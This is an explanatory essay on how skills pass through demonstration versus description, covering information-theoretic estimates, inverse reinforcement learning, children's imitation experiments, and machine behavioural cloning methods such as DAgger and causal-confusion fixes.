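The difference between 5.5 bits and 3 is fairly small, and the teacher can close it by saying "sixty-four degrees", provided the learner can turn that number into an angle about as precisely as they can see one. Sharper eyesight that halved the band to 2 degrees would add only one bit. Demonstrations have a larger advantage when several quantities matter at once. One sweep of an arm might show ten joint angles, which would carry 55 bits if they varied independently. Real joints do not move independently, so the true figure is lower. To describe the same sweep, a speaker would need ten phrases, and the listener would have to remember them all.

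For rules, however, a description carries more information than a demonstration. In the game with coloured shapes, where typed messages taught better than demonstrations, there were eight kinds of object, and each was either good or bad, which allows 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If they are all equally likely, one sentence that states the rule conveys 8 bits. One labelled example, such as a solid pink triangle that gains a point, eliminates half of the possible rules and so conveys 1 bit. A learner would need to see labelled examples of all eight kinds to learn the whole rule.

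The sentence can be short because both people already know what "pink" and "solid" mean. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language to a codebook, a table that speaker and listener share, with each word as an index into it. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand.

A few examples can also be enough to identify a rule if the learner already expects certain kinds of rule. Suppose the learner assumes that a single feature makes an object good, and that this feature is being blue, pink, square, triangular, solid or hollow. If a solid pink triangle gains a point, three of these six possible rules remain. If a hollow pink square then gains a point too, only "pink things are good" still fits. Two examples are enough here only because of the learner's assumption. If the true rule were "pink things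 are good, except solid squares", the same two examples would have led the learner to the wrong answer.

### Working out why someone did it

Most demonstrations do not come with labels. The observer sees what someone did and has to infer the reason. A common model of this assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them but sometimes don't. If R(a) is the reward of an action a, meaning how good it is by the person's own lights, then the probability of choosing it is

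P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(a′)),

where the sum covers every available action. In short, P(a) is proportional to exp(β R(a)). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and when β is very large the person almost always does what is best. Researchers call this a noisy-rational model. In a task with many steps, R(a) also has to include the reward the person can expect later as a result of the action.

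Inverse reinforcement learning runs the model backwards. The observer starts with several candidate reward functions, works out how probable the person's behaviour would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

For example, a walker comes to a lawn and takes the long path round it. If she minds about damaging the grass, the long path is better for her by 2. If she doesn't, it is worse by 1, because it takes longer. An observer who thinks the two equally likely beforehand, and sets β to 1, can calculate:

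P(long path | minds) = e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(long path | doesn't mind) = e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.27

P(minds | long path) = 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The observer began with one bit of uncertainty, and the walk removed only about a fifth of it. If the walker had said "I don't like to tread on the grass" and the observer had believed her, that would have removed all of it. If she takes the long path again the next day, the probability rises to about 0.91, and after a third time to 0.97. A single walk also reveals more when the walker chooses more reliably, and with β at 3 it would give 0.95.

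These figures hold only if the walker has just two possible reasons for taking the long path. She might instead be keeping her shoes dry, in which case each further walk would make the observer more confident of the wrong answer. Or she might take the long path out of habit, in which case the second and third walks would add hardly any new evidence. Even in this simple case, the conclusion depends heavily on which reasons the observer considers at the start. It is a harder question whether behaviour can ever establish what someone values.

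### Doing a task and showing it

The walker was not trying to tell anyone anything. Someone who wants to be understood can choose actions that are easier to interpret. In their model of showing, Ho and colleagues assume that the teacher knows how an observer will reason, and picks a performance j with probability proportional to

P(R | j)^α.

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours performances that would lead the observer to the right reward function. For example, suppose a teacher wants to convey the concept of an even number. A teacher who draws even numbers at random is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a pupil who saw the first set would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

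People behave roughly as the model predicts. In one experiment, 59 people moved a marker across a grid to one of three goals. Going up first made the goal clear sooner than going right and then up, because someone who started right might have been heading for a different goal. On trials where the route could make this difference, people who were showing a partner the goal chose the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who only wanted to reach it.

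In another experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one. White tiles were harmless, while each of three other colours, orange, purple and blue, could be harmless or take away two points. The players knew which colours were harmless. An observer who didn't know would face eight possibilities, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Half the players only tried to score points, and their efficient routes often revealed little about the tiles. The other half knew that someone would watch them and then play on a different grid. They crossed several safe colours when they could have used white tiles, and they returned to tiles they had already crossed an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the first group. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program learned the value of the tiles better from the second group's routes than from the efficient ones.

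The players in that game lost nothing by taking the extra steps. A cook with dinner guests waiting, or a surgeon in the middle of an operation, might show much less.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested whether human observers benefit too. Observers who watched someone showing the task had about 1.5 times the odds of judging a colour correctly as observers who watched someone just doing it. Some observers also learned that the person they watched was trying to communicate, which multiplied their odds by only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the teachers did rather than from observers knowing that they were being taught.

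The same paper describes a game with tiles that could make a player jump two squares. Strong jumper tiles did so three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time, so seeing one successful jump could raise an observer's probability that the tiles were strong from 0.5 to 0.75. This is about as much as an observer learns from the walk round the lawn. Players who were showing the task jumped often, and they were also more willing to jump where they might land on a red tile and lose 10 points. Taking that risk is evidence that the player expects the jump to work, even if it fails. Observers of these players had more than twice the odds of answering correctly, and this time it made no difference whether they knew the player was trying to communicate.

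Teachers do not always take this trouble, and in the game with coloured shapes most demonstrators just played well.

### Does more data mean more information?

Some people think that watching must teach more than listening because the eyes take in far more data than words supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar argument for training AI on video. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through the eyes. Xie and Alanwar cite an earlier version of his estimate, in which the child had taken in fifty times as much data as the largest collections of training text contain.

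The newer figure is plausible. Four years of twelve-hour days come to about 63 million seconds, so the child would receive roughly 13 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain.

But most of this data is unrelated to any particular skill. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits a second to stream, as Zimmer (2024) reports in the New York Times. At that rate, the twelve minutes of film that helped people cope with a robot's sideways push would amount to 3.6 billion bits. The viewers needed only the direction of the push and some idea of its strength, which take a few bits to specify.

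Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a similar example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so the stripes they saw lay within about 20 degrees of vertical. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned from a huge number of images only that orientation fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

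Zheng and Meister claim that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each one carries only about 1 bit. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion blindfold solver who studied one for about 5.5 seconds beforehand took in nearly 12 bits a second. Older experiments are consistent with this. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, the psychologist W. E. Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction times rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, as if they were gaining information at a constant rate.

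Speech conveys information at least as fast. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, France's national research organisation, reports that 17 languages all convey about 39 bits a second, because speakers of languages that pack more into each syllable produce fewer syllables per second. That estimate mostly ignores context. "Protein" is surprising by itself, but much less so at the end of a sentence about why people should eat fish. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from the half-minute or so of conversation before it, and got about 13 bits a second.

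By these figures, a person takes in about 600 bits by watching closely for a minute and about 800 by listening for a minute. Neither number measures how much of that information concerns the skill. Still, if a demonstration teaches a person more than an explanation does, it is probably because it delivers different information, such as the exact angle of a wrist, rather than more information overall.

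A good objection to using the 10-bit figure in this way is that Zheng and Meister count which keys the typist presses and treat the force and length of each keystroke as noise. That makes sense for their purpose because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, they are measuring how quickly a person can settle the outcome of a task, and a harder keystroke produces the same letter. But how the fingers move is a large part of what someone learning to type has to learn. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, whose reply Xie and Alanwar summarise, argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information people process.

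If they are right, a skilled movement contains far more detail than a human observer could consciously follow, and the bandwidth argument is stronger for machines with good sensors than for apprentices. But even a machine would have to work out which details belong to the skill.

### What is the teacher pointing at?

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem for the simplest kind of showing in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." The learner might reasonably suppose that "two" is a name for this particular group of nuts. Philosophers call an explanation by pointing an *ostensive definition*. Wittgenstein concluded that a learner can interpret any ostensive definition in more than one way.

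The teacher can point to two chairs next, which rules out some mistakes but not all. Or the teacher can say "This *number* is called 'two'", which helps only if the learner already knows what a number is. Wittgenstein makes the same point about chess. Holding up a piece and saying "This is the king" explains very little to someone who doesn't already know what a piece in a game is.

A single successful demonstration doesn't show which of its features were necessary. Suppose an observer notices 20 features of the way a sailor ties a knot, including which hand holds the rope and whether the sailor is standing. Any combination of the 20 might be what makes the knot hold, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. If the sailor ties the knot once and it holds, the observer can't rule out any of them, because every feature was present. If the sailor then ties the knot sitting down and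 it still holds, the observer can rule out standing and gains one bit of information. The remark "it doesn't matter whether you stand" would have provided the same information.

Learners can infer more from a single demonstration if they assume that people have reasons for what they do. If an action is awkward or takes extra effort, that is then evidence that it matters, just as taking the long path around a lawn is evidence that the walker cares about the grass.

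### What children copy

Very young children may consider why a demonstrator used a method when deciding whether to copy it. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. The researchers proposed that infants in the blanket group thought she used her head because her hands were busy, while those who saw her hands free inferred that she had some other reason, which made the odd method worth copying.

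Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011. Infants have to lean on their hands to bend forward that far, and the adult whose hands were free had rested them on the table. Infants may have copied her because they could match her movement to one of their own, rather than because they reasoned about her purposes.

Children often copy actions that plainly achieve nothing. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children tended to copy everything. When it was transparent, so they could see the stick hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step but the children kept doing it. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. Derek Lyons and colleagues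 found in 2007 that it persisted even when they had trained children to spot useless actions and asked them to leave those actions out.

Lyons and colleagues think that children take an adult's deliberate actions to be part of how the object works. Others think children see them as the proper way to do the task, as guests at a formal dinner copy the host's choice of fork. Either way, over-imitation looks foolish only when the learner can tell which actions are useless. The scientists who copied the layout of a working laser succeeded because they also copied its short lead, which they didn't know mattered.

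Children also pay attention to whether an action is meant for them. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman (2012), in which an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block down on some paperclips, and the clips stuck to it. Some children saw him drop the block and heard him say "Oops!", some saw him place it deliberately, and some heard him say "Look, watch this" before he placed it. The children then got similar but non-magnetic blocks. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" tried hardest to make the blocks pick up paperclips. Those who had seen him place the block deliberately without comment tried no harder than those who had seen him drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

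The three words suggested to the children that the event was worth learning from, and perhaps that the same thing would happen with other blocks, though they contained no information about magnets. The demonstration alone left that open, and a teacher can often settle it with a few words.

### Four corrections out of thirty

Teachers may not have to identify every feature that matters, as long as the features depend on one another. Miton and DeDeo (2022) explore this with a computer simulation in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*. They represent a practice such as horse riding as 30 features with two options each. For instance, a rider can lower or raise the hands, and relax or straighten the back. Some combinations feel easier than others. Lowered hands may go well with a relaxed back but badly with a straight one. Riders can feel when something is wrong, even though few could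 list these connections.

In the simulation, the learner begins with a random choice for each feature and keeps adjusting, guided by which combinations feel right. Meanwhile the teacher corrects a few features and ignores the rest. If σᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the option the learner has for feature i, the probability of ending up with a particular pattern is proportional to

exp(β Σ rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + τ Σ tᵢσᵢ).

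Here rᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j work better with matching options and negative if they work better with opposite ones. The number tᵢ is the option the teacher insists on for feature i, or zero if the teacher leaves that feature alone. The parameter β measures how sensitive the learner is to awkward combinations, and τ measures how firmly the teacher corrects. The formula has the same form as the noisy-rational model, with comfort in place of reward.

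With corrections to only 4 of the 30 features, about 70% of learners reproduced the whole practice perfectly. About 20% differed from the teacher on more than half of the features. Miton and DeDeo compared this with learners who copied each of the 30 features separately and made the same number of mistakes on average. Only about 0.1% of those learners got everything right, and 90% made between three and nine errors.

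Four bits of correction can settle 30 features, which allow about a billion patterns, because few of those patterns are stable. Miton and DeDeo find only about a dozen really stable ones in a network of this size. Someone who drifts slightly away from a stable pattern will feel the difference and drift back. Picking one pattern out of twelve takes log₂12, or about 3.6 bits, so the teacher only has to say which of the dozen to aim for, and the learner's own body and equipment supply the rest of the information.

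Nobody has yet shown that people learn to ride this way, but the model makes a testable prediction. Where teaching works like this, most pupils should do very well, a few should do terribly, and rather few should fall just short. Miton and DeDeo mention beginners at juggling who settle into passing one ball from hand to hand instead of throwing it. This is comfortable enough to become a habit but makes real juggling impossible, and a pupil who has built several such habits may have to start again.

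The simulation also gives the teacher a large advantage. A program chooses which four features to correct by trying each one in turn, keeping whichever brings learners closest to the target, and then looking for the best one to add. It can do this only because it has the complete pattern to compare learners with, which a real teacher with tacit knowledge lacks. A tradition might discover the right corrections by trial and error over many generations, as riding schools perhaps have, but the simulation starts with them already found.

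The corrections don't have to be demonstrations either. A fly-fishing instructor might tie a beginner's wrist to the rod, and a riding instructor might just shout "back straight!" If the model is right, a few well-chosen words could pass on a practice that no one can fully describe. Watching would teach much less, because a pupil on the sidelines can't feel the horse and so has nothing to fill in the other 26 features.

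## How do machines copy a skill they are shown?

The simplest way for a machine to copy a skill is to learn to predict what the demonstrator would do next. This often works while the machine stays in situations like the recorded ones. It can fail when a small error puts the machine in a situation the demonstrator never faced, or when the recording leaves out the reason for an action. Engineers have found fixes, but most require more than recordings of good performances.

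### Pilots who could not say how they flew

In the 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Interviews worked badly for skills that require constant quick reactions, such as flying. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, called such skills ordinarily tacit. But a program with enough examples of what an expert saw and did could construct rules that produced similar behaviour. Michie and Camacho called these sets of rules "clones". Bratko (1997) hoped to use the method to capture the skill of exceptional operators and pass it on to less gifted ones. By then, researchers had cloned the skills of people balancing poles, flying simulated aircraft and operating cranes.

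*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) is the best-known early example. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, following the same plan: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, make two turns, line up with the runway and land. According to Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001), the simulator logged up to 1,000 control actions per flight, or about 90,000 in all. It paired each action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, because people take time to react. The delay was an estimate, since nobody could tell what the pilot had reacted to.

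A program then turned the logs into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. Each pilot's autopilot had 28 trees, one for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because people can fly the same plan in different ways. For instance, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting either the throttle or the elevators.

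One pilot's take-off rule amounted to pulling back the stick once the aircraft was moving, until the nose had risen to a set angle. The finished autopilot flew very smoothly because the program had removed many of the pilot's mistakes and the corrections that followed them.

The program's rules described how to follow the flight plan, so the pilots' skill was tacit only in the sense that they could not explain it. The decision trees were often large and hard to understand, though, and the researchers had to simplify the rule for turning left drastically to print it in readable form. The rules need not resemble anything in the pilot's head, because they only had to produce similar actions.

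People still described part of the skill explicitly. The researchers told the pilots what the seven stages were and divided the logs by stage, and a programmer wrote the code that determined when one stage ended and the next began. Within a stage, the clone had no representation of a goal, so it could fail completely in situations outside the range of the recordings.

Bain and Sammut describe several attempts to make clones less brittle by separating goals from the actions that achieve them. In one, Stirling's CHURPS method of 1995, the expert estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how directly each control affected each goal. A program used these estimates to work out what to do in many situations, including when a control had failed. The method controlled the same simulated aircraft and a simulated steel mill. Researchers had turned to cloning partly to avoid questioning experts, but some of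 them returned to it with easier questions.

### Fitting a policy to the recordings

Most later systems use neural networks instead of decision trees, but the basic method is the same.

1. Record n performances, each as a sequence of situations and actions: (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), ..., (o_T, a_T).
2. Choose a network that takes a situation o and gives each possible action a a probability, π(a | o).
3. Adjust the network to make this sum, taken over every recorded pair, as small as possible:

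Σ log(1/π(a | o)).

4. Let the network choose the actions.

The sum is larger when the network gives low probabilities to the demonstrator's actions. With natural logarithms, an action given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one given a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimising the sum finds the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Language models learn to predict text with the same formula, with pieces of words in place of actions.

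If an action is a quantity such as a steering angle, engineers often assume that the demonstrator's choices vary around the predicted value in a bell curve of fixed width. Training the machine then means minimising the squared difference between the predicted angle and the recorded one.

### Why small errors grow

A network that predicts a driver's actions well may still drive badly, because its own actions determine which images it receives next. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the road from a position the driver never took. Its prediction there may be worse and take it further off course.

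Suppose a task has T steps, and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert would reach. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so it gets that step and all the later ones wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + ... + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length of the task. With one mistake per thousand steps, a 100-step task could have about 5 mistakes on average, and a 200-step task about 20. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

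*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the slightly looser limit T²ε and points out that errors do grow this fast in some problems. In others, the clone recovers from its mistakes by itself, and they do much less damage.

Recording more perfect performances may not help, because they do not show how to recover from mistakes. People have a similar difficulty when they watch an expert cope with a robot that pushes the expert's hand sideways. The hand moves almost straight, so they can see little of how the expert copes with the push.

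### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a repair called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

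They tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. With ordinary cloning, more laps by the expert did not improve the clone's driving because the laps were so similar. DAgger added about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. With an earlier method by two of the same researchers, which also consulted the expert, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

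In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert in this test was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but DAgger then recorded what the expert would do in those situations.

The human expert in the racing game did not have to explain anything. The expert supplied joystick positions, which don't describe driving any more than a recorded lap does. But the learner's driving, rather than the expert's, now determined which situations came up, as when a driving instructor lets a pupil take the wheel and corrects what the pupil does.

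DAgger also has a better mathematical guarantee than cloning. Suppose a policy makes mistakes at a rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and each mistake adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The total extra loss is then at most uTε, where T is the length of the task. If u is small, this bound grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, and in driving, learning how to recover from each of a clone's mistakes this way would put the driver in danger.

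### When a longer task is no harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than the T² limit suggests. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the engineer chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's, and fits the recordings by maximum likelihood, then the clone's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

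8R log(2N/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recordings and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The formula does not include the length of the task, T. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recordings, the shortfall is at most about 8.5% of R, with 95% confidence, for a task of any length. If each step can earn one point, R and the possible shortfall both grow in proportion to T, not T².

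The proof counts whole performances instead of single steps. The expert's and the clone's performances are identical until the clone first does something different. The chance that they differ at some point is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. A longer task gives the clone more chances to make a mistake, but a longer recording also contains more points where a wrong policy would differ from the expert.

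The advantage depends on using largely the same policy throughout the task. If the engineer has to learn a separate rule for every step, the T² penalty can return, though methods like DAgger do help in that case. The penalty can also return if none of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. If the expert's actions vary at random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the task's length, and consulting the expert does not remove that requirement in general.

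Foster and colleagues found that length had little effect on how well a program copied an expert in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The experts were neural networks, and the clones had the same design, so an exact match was possible. It may not be possible when the demonstrator is human. In another test, where the program had to close a series of brackets in the right order, longer sequences were harder to copy, apparently because they required a more complicated policy from the expert.

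Consulting the expert can still help for other reasons. Suppose an expert makes an elaborate first move but could easily recover from a poor one. A learner that has only recordings must copy the elaborate move, while one that can ask the expert may skip it and learn how to recover instead.

### Why physical movements are harder

A clone can press the same button as the expert, but it is unlikely to turn a wheel to exactly the same angle. This undermines the argument above, which depends on how long the two performances stay identical. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get closer to the right value with more examples and still almost never match it exactly.

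They also prove that the resulting errors can grow much faster than T². In some systems, the error of every ordinary smooth policy grows with the length of the task at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves.

Suppose there are two machines that each come to rest if left alone. The expert makes corrections that suit each machine, but the corrections for one would make the other swing out of control. The recordings don't show enough to identify which machine the learner has. A policy that copies the corrections may therefore make one of the machines unstable, while a policy that does nothing is safe but does not imitate the expert. The recordings don't show how the machine would respond to actions the expert did not take.

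This is a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking task also had continuous controls, but its errors did not grow with length. Simchowitz and colleagues also find several ways to avoid it. One is *action chunking*, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. In a simulation of one difficult system, ordinary cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and carrying out chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. However, doing nothing gave smaller errors in the end than any of the learned policies, so this was an unusually unfavourable test.

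Engineers can also improve the recordings. Plain cloning avoids the rapid growth in error if the expert's performances cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses adding random disturbances while the expert performs. The expert has to correct them, so the recordings show recoveries that a flawless performance would omit. Unlike DAgger, this does not require going back to the expert after training has begun.

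### The flight the pilot meant to make

A Stanford group had earlier taught a model helicopter aerobatics by learning how it responded to the controls and what the pilot was trying to do. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) explains why the group did not simply write down the path for a flip. The helicopter has to be able to fly the path, and finding such a path requires an accurate model of how the helicopter behaves throughout the manoeuvre, which no textbook formula can predict from its dimensions. When the group did specify paths by hand, the controllers often worked less well.

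According to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, the demonstrator was Garett Oku, a radio-control pilot. He flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the group typically used the best five flights. None was perfect, but they went wrong in different ways.

The group treated each flight as an inaccurate copy of one intended path. If yₖ(t) is the helicopter's recorded state at time t in flight k, and z is the intended path, then

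yₖ(t) = z(τₖ(t)) + error.

The function τₖ accounts for the pilot flying some parts faster on one attempt than on another. The program started without the intended path or the timing, so it estimated the timing from a provisional path, used that timing to improve the path, and repeated both steps.

The program looked for a path that fitted both the recordings and its model of the helicopter, because simply averaging the flights would not work. At a given moment the helicopter might be upright in one flight and already upside down in another, and the average of the two might not resemble any point on the intended path. Even with the timing aligned, the average path might be impossible for a helicopter to fly.

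The group first built a model of the helicopter's flight from 20 minutes of flying in which the pilot deliberately made a variety of abrupt control movements. The model was good enough for gentle flight, but during aerobatics its predictions of vertical acceleration could be wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. The group used the demonstrations to correct it for each part of a manoeuvre. A separate program then worked out how to keep the helicopter close to the intended path. If the helicopter flew badly, the group used data from that flight to improve the model again.

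The helicopter could learn a new manoeuvre in less than an hour, and it flew whole airshows without pausing to hover between tricks. Coates, Abbeel and Ng report in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* that it outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. The 2010 paper, which covers more manoeuvres, makes the slightly weaker claim that its controllers flew as well as the pilot and often better.

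Several imperfect demonstrations can together convey something that no single one contains, but only if their errors differ. If the pilot had drifted left on every flip, nothing in the recordings would have shown that the drift was a mistake.

The helicopter also flew a manoeuvre called chaos, often considered the hardest in aerobatics, although the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot. Recordings of flips cannot by themselves specify a different manoeuvre, so the engineers must have supplied the rest. The program's skill was also narrower than the pilot's. According to a description quoted by Live Science, Oku can fly amazing aerobatics with helicopters he has never seen, whereas the program would have needed new flight data for a helicopter that handled differently.

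### Copying the wrong cause

A recording shows which things happened together but not which of them made the demonstrator act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained to copy the driver can predict the braking very well from the light alone if it sees the dashboard. But when the model is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives better.

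Something similar seems to happen with a car's recent path. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which one clone received that path as input and another did not.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

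The clone with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a good deal, and the comparison does not prove that the clone had mistaken an effect for a cause. De Haan and colleagues tested this more directly in their own experiments by training clones to play Atari games such as Pong with a symbol in the corner of the screen showing the expert's previous action. The clones still predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to play well or failed altogether.

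Testing a clone on more recordings of the expert does not reveal the problem, because the misleading pattern holds in those too. To find the real causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of the available information. They then let it play using different subsets and favoured those that led to higher scores. For Pong they reduced each image to 30 numbers, which allows about a billion subsets. Instead of trying them all, they estimated how much each number contributed to the score. Within tens of games the clone had learned to ignore the symbol.

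They also tried asking the expert what to do when the subsets led to different actions. This worked on two simpler control tasks with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but not on the Atari games. Both methods rely on separating an image into independent features, and the researchers tested them only in fairly simple settings with misleading information they had added themselves.

Later researchers looked for fixes that need less trial and error. A common form of the problem is a clone that repeats its previous action, because experts often do the same thing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets that pattern specifically, so the clone does not have to perform the task during training. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting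 conditions instead. In the car example, this would mean starting some drives with the light already on, to see whether the light affects the driver's braking. They tested the idea on two simple control tasks.

*GABRIL* (2025) records where the demonstrator looks and uses this during training to discourage the clone from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. If the driver looks at the pedestrian before the car slows down, that gives a useful clue the driver doesn't have to put into words. Words would also work in this case, since an engineer who was told that the light comes on *because* the driver brakes would know to cover the dashboard.

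### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner can see

A clone that can pick out the right causes will still fail if the recording does not contain them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who faces two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The learner sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not the information the expert received.

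If the prize is equally often in each box, the learner correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. It also learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. If it then chooses a box at random and treats the choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

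The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, because the expert knew. The learner's choice is not evidence, because the learner was guessing. The repair is to treat the learner's own actions as *interventions*, which Ortega and colleagues write as do(a):

P(prize | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The learner should therefore draw conclusions only from the results of its actions. If it opens a box and finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in the other box. Imitating the recordings directly would not teach this, since the expert never finds a frog. In longer tasks, a policy that draws conclusions this way can gradually work out what the expert knew, and under broad conditions it eventually acts like the expert.

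One way to train such a policy is to let the learner act and then correct it using what the expert would have done. This resembles DAgger, but the expert's corrections are not enough if the learner cannot see the information they depend on. In the Super Mario test, the expert program could read the game's full internal state, while the learner saw only image features and a short history. DAgger's best policy got about 3,000 units through stages that averaged roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units. The missing information may explain part of the shortfall, although the learner's simple linear policy may also have contributed.

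A demonstrator's private knowledge causes less trouble when the learner can observe signs of it. A trainee who cannot feel how hard a surgeon is pushing might see the tissue stretch, and a clone with a good camera might learn from the same sign. The two closed boxes offer no such sign. Treating its choice as an intervention keeps the learner from being falsely confident, but its first guess is still right only half the time. To do better, it needs the one bit of information that the expert was told, which is missing from the recording.

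## Do robots that understand instructions still need to be shown?

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language still have to learn how to move, mostly from recordings of people and other robots. But much of this training now happens before anyone has a particular task in mind, so a new task may need only a few minutes of demonstration, and sometimes none.

### Building a vision-language-action model

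A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text, much of it from the internet, and can answer questions about a photograph. They then train it on recorded robot movements, each with a label such as "clean up the kitchen".

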